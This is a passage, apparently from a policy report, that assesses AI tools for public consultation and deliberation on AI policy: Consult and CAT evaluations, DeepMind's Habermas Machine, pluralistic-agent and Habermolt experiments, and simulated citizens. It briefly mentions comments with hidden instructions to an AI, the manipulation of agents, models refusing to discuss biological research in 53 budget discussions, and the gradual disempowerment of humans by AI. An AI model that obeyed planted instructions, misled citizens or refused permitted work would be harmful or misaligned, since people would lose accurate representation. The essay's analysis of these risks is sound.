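Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, judged the tool generally good at assigning themes in the Scottish case, where reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The benefits consultation was a much larger test, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers there left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and that two people reviewing the same response chose identical themes only 65% of the time. The incubator concluded that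 Consult was at least as good as a human process.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test favoured Consult. Both reviewers started with Consult's answer and edited it. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of answers unchanged, both will leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73²). Two editors will therefore tend to differ from each other more than either differs from the original text, even if that text is poor.

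The Department for Transport's blind test avoided this problem because analysts coded 11 questions without seeing the tool's work. CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had found, compared with 90% on live consultations. The blind result is the better guide, although the two sets of data differed, so seeing the AI's answer first may not explain the whole gap. Where the department could compare the two, CAT agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. AI sorting is probably about as reliable as human sorting, and neither is very precise.

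The government makes a more misleading comparison in its account of the water review. It reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This favours Consult, which could match either group, whereas each group could match only the other. A third group of people who independently matched each expert group 55% of the time would have matched at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²). The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, at 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against each group and 0.74 between the groups.

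### Which views go missing?

Consult misses themes more often than it adds ones that aren't there. Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. These changes moved themes by only half a place on average in the ranking, but the incubator excluded from that ranking any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question.

Critics expect AI summaries to do the most damage to rare themes. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into "community impact" or drop them. At 2% of comments, they would also fall below the incubator's 5% cut-off, so its ranking test would not reveal the loss. Weinberg also warns that AI summaries smooth over disagreements and tend to adopt the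 framing of majority-language speakers.

Weinberg's cases are hypothetical, but the concern is serious for AI policy. Asking the public is useful partly because a few people know things that most don't, like the night-shift nurse who sees how tired staff use a chatbot. Counting themes would give the nurse's observation almost no weight. CAT sensibly lists rare themes separately as "golden insights", although some officials were unsure how these differed from the main themes.

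Tests have so far found little bias. Consult's accuracy did not vary with whether people reported a disability. The Department for Transport also found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but it tested only three questions, and its respondents came from an online research panel. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse. The department tested how CAT assigns themes but not how it finds them. People who write in an unusual way are the most likely to be misread, and the data included very few of them.

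Human checks are fairly quick. Reviewers of the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds per response, so one person could check a random sample of 1,000 in about a day. That would catch most systematic errors, but a view held by 2% of respondents would appear only about 20 times. The UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without having officials review every response, though officials will still review the themes. They will also need to watch for sabotage, such as comments containing hidden instructions to the AI system. The Department for Transport is still testing this risk.

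### Washington's open-ended pilot

In July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first US city to use deliberation.io, a platform from researchers at MIT and Stanford, according to the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025). People answer a question anonymously, read and vote on other answers, revise their own and respond to follow-up questions. Software then selects a representative range of views to show them, so that the loudest do not dominate.

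Washington, D.C., asked participants on its civic engagement platform, "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" The question is close to a funding decision, but it assumes that the city should support AI and leaves out what AI should not be allowed to do. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported four months later that the city was still collecting answers and had set no end date. The city did not check whether participants lived there because it also wanted to hear from commuters. Officials said they understood residents better, but they named no policy that had changed. The platform can collect views within minutes, but that does not speed up policymaking if the city has not set a date for using them.

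### How the Habermas Machine works

The best evidence on AI mediators comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never talk to one another. The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a text:

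1. **Opinions.** About five people each spend five minutes writing their view on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes a number of possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts how each person would rank these statements, judging from the opinion that person wrote.
4. **Selection.** The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. Participants then see the leading statements and rank them for themselves, which decides the winner.
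5. **Critiques.** Each person privately writes what is wrong or missing in the winning statement.
6. **Revision.** The system writes new statements that take account of the critiques and selects among them in the same way. Participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The way the system counts rankings favours compromise. Suppose it predicts the following for five people:

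| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower the age to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age to 16 |
| One | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

The local-elections statement wins because it beats each rival head to head. Three of the five prefer it to lowering the voting age for all elections, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. If only first choices counted, it would come last with one vote. The counting rule also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

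### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The AI's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Professionals might well have done better. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, although people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. The more important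 difference is that the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 points and one split 4–1 scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, the same as if one group in five had moved from 3–2 to 4–1 and the others had not changed. In a separate experiment, 372 people read each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups did not become less divided. Mediation therefore made a difference, but it may not have needed to come from an AI, since opinions moved together in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

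The results for minorities are mixed. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Tessler and colleagues measured how close the statements came to each side's opinions, and the minority had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Critiques therefore gave the minority more influence on the text than its share of the group. But people were more likely to move towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

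The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the changes in opinion.

Participants covered nine questions in three hours partly because they skipped the step in which an assembly learns about its subject. They heard no experts and received no evidence. On frontier AI, learning is probably the step citizens need most. The Habermas Machine also can't check facts, so if five people wrongly believe that chatbots can only produce text, it may give them a fair and well-written statement about AI safety that rests on that mistake.

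### Participation, quality and equality

By January 2026, most of the same team had described how much they thought the method could achieve. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite these rules, and the new version was widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

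They use a "trilemma" described by James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, have them think carefully, and give each an equal say, but it usually manages only two of the three:

- An election has broad participation and equal votes, but it does not require anyone to discuss the issues.
- An online forum can have many participants and real discussion, but the loudest or best organised dominate.
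- A deliberative poll has careful discussion among equals, but only a few hundred people can take part.

The team thinks AI could ease the conflict, because a mediator that reads everyone's text could give a thousand people careful and equal attention. They do not claim to have shown this, and had tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five. They warn that a statement written to please a thousand people might be short and bland. Nobody could easily check whether it reflected all their opinions.

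One proposal is to divide a thousand people among 100 virtual tables of ten, with the AI finding a common statement for each table. The AI would then combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one. People could check the statement at each level, which they can't do if a single model processes everything at once.

The weakness of this plan is that a minority's point can be lost at every stage. If each of the three stages keeps the point 80% of the time, it gets through all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). An organiser could reduce the loss by passing each table's main objection upwards along with its statement. Tessler and colleagues want researchers to test the method in real settings before anyone relies on it.

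Using the system for real decisions would also give people a reason to misrepresent their views. It relies on participants writing what they really think, but someone who learned how it works could exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement their way. The team leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when the result mattered, and who should run the system.

### Several statements instead of one

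When a group disagrees, researchers in a field called generative social choice use AI to write a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single statement. The slate represents the group's opinions in proportion to how many members hold each one. *Habermolt* credits Fish and colleagues (2025) with the theory behind this method.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, so that each should stand for 20. The AI looks for a statement that 20 of them would all strongly support and assigns those 20 to it. It repeats this with the remaining 80, then with 60, until everyone has a statement. Choosing the five most popular statements instead could mean that all five represent the same 60 people.

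The method has a mathematical guarantee, provided that the AI finds the best statements and predicts people's support correctly. In any group of 20 people who would all support the same statement to a given degree, at least one will be assigned a statement they support at least that much. The slate therefore can't leave such a group completely unrepresented. The method of equal shares for dividing a budget uses similar reasoning.

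The guarantee is limited because it applies to only one member of the group, not all 20. It also does not cover smaller groups. The 200 people in Weinberg's example are 2% of the total, so the slate would need 50 statements before the guarantee covered them. An official who receives a slate of five conflicting statements about when to release a model still has to make the decision, but knows what the disagreement is about.

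### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's purpose, however well it works. Zaghouani (2026) summarises several of their arguments in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Volpe argues that a process built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, which requires people to be free to work out and defend their own views. Volpe reads Habermas as never having said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already involves a view of what democracy is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that such tools can take the politics out of political questions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the 2024 experiments, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships on which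 participation depends.

The objection to consensus is strong when the subject is AI's limits. Nearly everyone, including the companies, would support the statement "Companies should take appropriate safety measures before releasing powerful AI", but it would settle nothing. The Habermas Machine picks statements by predicted approval, which gives vague statements some advantage. Its statements were informative in small groups, but nobody knows whether they would still be informative with thousands of people. A simple test would be to show the final statement to strangers and ask which of two specific policies it requires. An even split would show that the statement is too vague to decide between them.

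Tessler and colleagues reply that people can find common ground without all thinking alike. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which sets the agenda for a later meeting. They also regard the AI's text as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject, not as binding policy. This is a good answer in principle, but a system trained to maximise approval will not necessarily write the most useful account of a disagreement.

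AI can also help a discussion without aiming for agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation received optional suggestions for rewording their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but policy positions did not change. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that enforces rules of discussion, which risks being paternalistic, from AI that helps people follow rules they already accept.

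Zaghouani would keep the mediator but make it answerable to participants. Each clause of a statement would link to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times a round. Nothing would take effect until people had ratified it. These rights would address much of the complaint about hidden choices, but they would slow the process. If 1,000 people used all three challenges, someone would have to settle 3,000 disputes each round. Zaghouani proposes to test this design but has no results yet.

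### Landemore's three-tier plan

The most ambitious plan for using these tools is for a global constitution for AI. Landemore proposed it in August 2026 in three tiers, with the quickest first:

1. **Consultation through chatbots.** AI companies would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Their models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months, broken down by region where views differ.
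2. **Online deliberation.** People around the world would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft. No court would enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives campaigners a standard to hold them to.

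The first tier is technically feasible. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users in one week, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users. But most people do not use any given chatbot, and Landemore accepts that a draft based on unrepresentative users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, however, and the plan was motivated by the concern that there may be only a few years to act.

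Collecting more answers from chatbot users would not make up for the absence of non-users. Suppose a quarter of the world's people use these chatbots, and 40% of users but 60% of everyone else want strict limits on AI, so that the overall figure is 55%. A consultation of users would give 40%, whether a thousand or a hundred million of them replied. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole population would usually give a figure within about three points of 55%. The organisers should therefore interview a random sample of non-users in each region alongside the chatbot consultation, even though this would be slower and more expensive.

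Company control is a harder problem, because the firms whose limits are under discussion would ask the questions and own the models that summarise the answers. Landemore suggests that several companies' models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements. That would help outsiders trace how the text developed, but it might not improve it. Zaghouani cites an experiment in which picking the best of several AI answers beat the best multi-model deliberation by a factor of six. It would be safer to publish the participants' answers without names and let universities in several countries summarise them again with models that no AI company runs. If the summaries differed on an important point, people could read a sample of the answers to find out why.

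Another concern is the models' own values, which Landemore warns are often extreme. Her warning rests on an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey of 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those countries. The models also tended to reduce the variety of moral views.

A model with unusual values could summarise other people's values accurately, as a good interpreter can translate a speech they disagree with. The British tests of the Habermas Machine found no sign of political slant in its effects. But the participants all lived in one country, and a worldwide consultation would include many views that are rare in the models' training data. Organisers could test beforehand whether a model reports such views accurately by giving it 1,000 answers of which, say, 300 object to AI on religious grounds, and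 checking whether the summary reports about 30%. They should repeat the test in every major language.

The second tier relies on existing technology. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes dozens of deliberations on Stanford's platform between 2018 and 2025. The software gives each speaker a turn and keeps the group to a timed agenda. In earlier research that Tessler and colleagues cite, participants rated such discussions as highly as ones with human moderators. A global deliberation with a million people would be more than 150 times as big as the largest forum in Meta's series, which had nearly 6,500.

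Paying a million people for eight hours at $12.50 an hour, the rate Snohomish County's members received, would cost $100 million, less than 1% of the price of the $15 billion data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Finding them by lottery would be much harder than paying them, because no list of the world's population exists.

AI would speed up the third tier least, because national assemblies have to recruit members, hear witnesses and wait for governments to respond, and referendums need laws and campaigns. Public institutions are poorly prepared to supervise the AI tools they would use. Weinberg finds that most lack the staff to evaluate them and depend on private vendors, and that AI in deliberation, unlike voting technology, has no international standard.

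Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes fixed. But a company that liked the draft could call it the will of humanity and lose interest in paying for the slower tiers. If the draft expired after two years unless a citizens' assembly had ratified it, companies that wanted to rely on it would have a reason to let the assemblies finish.

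## AI agents that deliberate on a citizen's behalf

AI mediators still need people to take part and give their views. An AI representative would instead be an agent that learns one person's views and argues for them in a discussion the person does not attend. If it worked well, a citizen could have a say in dozens of decisions about AI while doing other things.

### Augmented democracy

In 2018, César Hidalgo, who directs a research centre on collective learning, proposed AI agents that deliberate on citizens' behalf, an idea he called augmented democracy. *Augmented Democracy* describes giving each citizen a "digital twin", software that predicts how that person would vote on each bill before parliament. People would volunteer their data, correct the twin's mistakes about them, and choose its algorithm from an open marketplace.

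Hidalgo wants to solve a shortage of attention. Madrid let residents decide how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a website that puts Senate bills to the public gets a few thousand votes per bill. Deliberation takes far more time than voting. Each member of Snohomish County's assembly gave about 40 hours to one question, so a citizen who gave the same time to each of ten AI decisions a year would need ten working weeks.

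Hidalgo proposed only unofficial, nonbinding experiments and did not want to replace parliaments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* goes further and suggests that AI representatives could take part in state and even federal deliberations, so that people would rely less on elected lawmakers. It does not recommend that AI representatives fully replace human participation.

In 2018 Hidalgo thought the technology for such agents was not ready, but language models have since made them more plausible. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on people's opinions of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that inferred them from each person's political side. That rule is fairly easy to beat, because many voters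 disagree with their own side on something. Predicting a vote is also easier than arguing for it.

AI policy gives citizens a second reason to send an agent. Some decisions depend on technical tests that take training to understand, or on information that companies and governments will not share with the public, such as how a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An AI representative could in principle read such information, argue its citizen's case and then be deleted to keep the information secret.

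### The pluralistic agents experiments

The best evidence on AI representatives appeared in November 2026. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, call them "pluralistic agents" and tested them on AI policy. All the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which sells the kind of technology they were testing. Their process has three parts:

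1. **Interview.** An agent asks one person three questions about the topic.
2. **Discussion.** Five agents, each with a different person to represent, send one message each per round.
3. **Drafting.** A separate AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy after every round and revises it after the next. Its last draft is the group's policy.

In the first stage, which had no human participants, the researchers had a language model write life stories for 368 imaginary Americans, whom they call personas. Agents then represented these personas in 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. The resulting policies had much in common. Of these, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 protected agents from being penalised for reporting a problem.

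Personas found the rule they had most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in 69% of the policies that other groups had written without them. Much of the success therefore came from the personas wanting the same things. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed, whereas real people would probably have been harder to satisfy.

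The researchers therefore made the agents divide a budget among four priorities. For biological research, these were holding developers accountable, freedom for scientists, medical innovation and tight restrictions. As in real budget decisions, giving more to one priority left less for the others. But no money was at stake, and it is unclear what a 30% share for "freedom" would pay for.

### What gives an agent more influence

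The budget experiment started 6,000 discussions, of which 5,947 counted, because the models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. Anthis and colleagues measured a persona's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one the persona wanted:

*similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets*

Suppose a persona wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the sum because every point taken from one priority is added to another and would otherwise be counted twice.

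Most people's budgets overlap a good deal anyway, so a similarity of 80 is less impressive than it sounds. In a follow-up that used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the group raised the average similarity between the final budget and what the persona wanted from 69% to 75%.

The same follow-up shows how much each factor mattered. The figures in the first two rows are based on the assumption that the average effect holds across the whole range the researchers tested.

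| Change | Effect on similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 points |
| Least cooperative setting instead of most cooperative | +3.1 points |
| Asking for exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.5 points |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | +1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | +1.3 points |
| Logical arguments instead of emotional appeals | No significant effect |

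The main experiment used models from five companies and found the same pattern. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least, with no significant differences among the other three. Agents that asked for more than their persona wanted did worse than agents that gave the true figures, though in the Gemini follow-up the two groups did about equally well.

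These effects are large compared with the six points that a persona gains on average from having an agent. If they simply add up, a persona whose agent wrote long, stubborn messages with exact numbers would gain about 10 points. One whose agent wrote short, friendly messages without numbers would gain about 1.5 points, despite formally having an equal voice.

### How people rated being represented

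The researchers then recruited Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants. Each person tried three processes in random order, on three different AI topics, then rated all three processes from 1 to 10.

| Process | What the person did | Average rating |
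|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Took part in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Answered an agent's questions, then followed the discussion as it argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered questions, then read along as one AI system wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

In the "direct discussion", the other four participants were AI agents playing imaginary people. Because no group of humans met, the experiment does not show how AI representatives compare with a citizens' assembly. Opinions split evenly when people were asked to compare their agent with a discussion among humans, but nobody had experienced such a discussion in the study.

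Anthis and colleagues report that, on one of their three measures of satisfaction, pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The figures for the other two measures were lower.

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
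| Final ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | 53% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

All the differences except those in the final ratings are in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different scales. Converted to standard deviations, the final ratings give 58%, so "roughly half" would be a fairer summary for satisfaction than "two-thirds". The result for fairness is stronger, because people's ratings of the agents and of direct discussion did not differ significantly.

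Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Perceived accuracy explained virtually none of their preference for speaking for themselves, so a more accurate agent might not satisfy them much better. Many people probably just like to take part. Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion and were glad to have a representative take part for them.

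Participants worried most that people would manipulate the agents to influence the result, and 80% were at least moderately worried about this. They worried somewhat less about biased representation and a narrower range of views. One complained of having "no agency", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more than the average participant did. If citizens could choose, many might therefore pick stubborn agents, which would give them more influence and make agreement harder for everyone.

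The experiments did not test the second reason for using agents, because the topics needed no specialist knowledge and no agent saw confidential information. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

### What happens when people leave their agents alone

The participants in that study followed the discussion as it happened, but an AI representative is meant to let people be absent. *Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name that tested this. Each user's agent interviews them and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views, and writes an opinion. Agents also propose joint statements and rank everyone's proposals. The highest-ranked statement wins, but new opinions can overturn it at any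 time.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents. Agents wrote more similar opinions when they didn't first interview the user on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions in one discussion opened with "Technical safety governance is". The agents were apparently repeating what the underlying model tends to write about the subject. Neither longer profiles nor agents that users ran on other systems made the opinions more varied.

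Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the result suggests that an agent needs to ask its user about each new question, which takes up some of the time that agents are meant to save.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement and concluded that a statement can be specific or widely acceptable but can hardly be both. The evidence is thin because it covers only ten discussions, and the two AI judges who assessed the results disagreed widely. One judge found that a deliberately specific statement written by an AI system represented users better than a plain summary in 26% of clear cases, while the other found this in 87%.

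The most important finding is that few users corrected their agents. Users could edit anything their agent had written, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. When a user corrected the agent's memory, the site did not change what the agent had already said elsewhere. Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check their agent when the outcome will change nothing. People might be more careful if a real decision about AI depended on the result, but Habermolt cannot show whether they would.

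### AI representatives for shareholders

Company votes might be a good place to test AI representatives, because they have real consequences and few small investors take part. Many people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. When the fund company Vanguard let small investors choose among preset voting policies in a pilot, 2% did so. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), including Landemore, propose that an AI representative learn each investor's views and vote accordingly. They have a research plan but have not tested the proposal.

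Each investor's agent would estimate the probability that the investor supports a proposal, and the fund would weight each estimate by the money invested. Suppose shareholders vote on whether an AI company must let outsiders test its models before release. One investor holds 40% of a small fund and is 90% likely to support this. Two others hold 35% and 25%, and each is 40% likely to support it. Weighted support is 0.36 + 0.14 + 0.10, or 60%. If the fund instead converts each estimate to a yes or a no before weighting, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support falls to 40%. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would therefore vote yes under the first method and no under the second, even though the agents' estimates are the same.

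Votes in proportion to money are also a poor model for citizenship. A public wealth fund that used the method could give everyone the same weight.

Fulay and colleagues hope that agents could eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. That would come closer to the purpose of deliberation, but it would also make mistakes hard to detect, because the fund could always answer an investor's objection by saying that a better-informed version of them would have agreed. The researchers accept that they still need a way to do this without imposing a single "correct" preference. They want agents to show people the reasoning behind a vote so that people can reject it.

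They also point out that most small investors have so little influence now that even an imperfect agent would probably increase it. Most citizens have similarly little influence over AI policy, so an imperfect agent would probably increase theirs too.

### What is lost when the person is absent

People who deliberate often change their minds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's own preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 after their agent had spoken for them. The difference is small, but everyone in the experiment had followed the discussion, whereas a citizen who slept while their agent deliberated would have heard none of the arguments.

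Letting an agent change its position on a person's behalf creates a new problem. Suppose a nurse opposes AI in emergency rooms because she believes it cannot explain its decisions, and another agent shows that one system can. If her agent gives way, it supports something she has never considered, but if it does not, the discussion is just an exchange of fixed positions. In the experiment, agents could adapt their arguments and say what the person might accept, but they could not accept a proposal on the person's behalf. It would be better for the agent to take the new argument back to the nurse and ask her, though this would again take more of her time.

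Delegating to an agent also weakens accountability, because a citizen can correct or dismiss the agent only after finding out what it said. Most Habermolt users never corrected anything. Confidential information makes oversight even harder, because an agent that changed its position after reading a secret safety test could not fully explain why. Its citizen would have to trust the agent and whoever ran it.

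Good representation is hard to define. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* defines it as producing the same outcome that the person's own participation would have produced. In a large group that test is very easy to pass, because one vote among thousands rarely changes the result, however badly the agent casts it. The definition also leaves out consent. Low and Duys acknowledge that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

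A Swiss proposal addresses consent by leaving the binding vote to citizens. According to Swissinfo, their digital twins would vote first in a non-binding round of a referendum. After a public debate about the result, citizens would cast the real votes and could change their twin's choice. But if most of them accepted that choice without checking it, as Habermolt's users mostly did, the second round would add little beyond formal approval.

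Taking part may also benefit citizens. DemNext's *New Paper: Deliberative Muscles & AI* lists seven capacities that assemblies exercise, including reasoning, collaboration and imagination, and warns that too much automation could leave people less able to take part in democratic life. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that takes the opposite approach to Habermolt, using AI characters to teach people to find consensus themselves.

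Low and Duys reply that agents are for decisions that people now have no part in because it would cost too much to bring them together. That is a good answer as long as agents add to human deliberation rather than replace it. But a council that could consult 100,000 agents in an afternoon might well stop paying 40 residents to meet for three weekends.

### When some people have better agents

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes three ways AI agents can make people unequal, all of which matter for public decisions: some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some have fewer. Low and Duys warn that someone could influence Habermolt's result by sending in several agents, so any binding process would have to check that each agent belongs to a different person.

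The clearest evidence about how an agent's quality affects outcomes comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees without consulting them. In two of four parallel versions of the market, a coin toss decided whether an employee's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

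The employees did not seem to notice. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A citizen with a weak agent would probably find the disadvantage even harder to spot, since a public policy has no price to compare.

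Aggressive instructions had no significant effect in the market, but uncooperative agents gained influence in the budget experiment. This may be because a seller can refuse a low offer and wait for another buyer, while the Policy Writer had to produce a budget from whatever the agents said. An agent that kept insisting could therefore move the draft toward its position without penalty.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone and a rule that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could make bargaining fairer. But it does not suit public decisions, because everyone affected has to be in the same discussion, and separating strong agents from weak ones would separate rich citizens from poor ones.

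A free public agent is more promising. The organiser could give every citizen the same model, limit the length of messages and vary the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a similar limit, a fixed number of turns for each agent, but have not tested it. But any slant in the model would affect every citizen's agent, and the company that built it would gain influence over the whole process. Letting people choose among several approved models of similar strength would reduce that risk, although, judging by Habermolt's results, the opinions might still sound much alike.

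Unequal agents are not necessarily worse than what exists now. Companies already send professional lobbyists to discussions about AI rules, and most citizens send nobody. A mediocre agent might narrow that gap, provided companies could not send better agents of their own.

### Simulated citizens who stand for nobody

An AI representative speaks for a particular person, who can in principle correct it, whereas a simulated citizen is an AI-generated character who represents no real person. The 368 personas in the budget experiment were simulated citizens, as were the four participants who joined each human in direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues say their personas probably don't match any real population.

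| | AI representative | Simulated citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its views | An interview with a real person | A description that an AI system wrote or a researcher chose |
| Who can correct it | The person it represents | Nobody |
| Sensible use | Adding absent people's views to a discussion | Rehearsing and testing a process |
| Main danger | Misrepresenting someone who never checks | Passing for public opinion |

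The boundary between predicting people's behaviour and representing them can blur. Start-ups now build digital copies of real people from surveys or personal data to predict what they will do. Even an accurate copy is not a representative, and Low and Duys object that the people copied cannot see or change their copy's output.

Rountree and Gastil, in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, recommend using simulations to supplement human judgement. An organiser could put an assembly's question to a few hundred simulated citizens to find confusing wording or a missing option before paying anyone to attend. Mistakes in the simulation would do little harm, because real members would still deliberate afterwards.

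Using the same simulation to decide the question would be different. In an essay for *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025), Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace genuine participation. Their objection is especially strong for AI policy. If a company asked 10,000 simulated citizens whether to release its next model, the answer would come from a language model, possibly the company's own, and not from the public.

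## Whether citizens' decisions can keep their force as AI grows more capable

A company could openly leave citizens out by polling simulated ones instead. Citizens could also keep their elections, assemblies and petitions while the results mattered less and less. They might lose their bargaining power, or rely on AI so heavily that they approve whatever it advises. AI could mislead them or drown them out. They might also decide too late, or without knowing what AI companies have built.

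### When governments no longer need people's work

Governments listen to citizens partly because the law requires it and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could remove this need little by little, without hostile machines or any single breakthrough. As AI took over more of what people do, humans would lose influence over the economy and the state, and this loss could eventually amount to an existential catastrophe.

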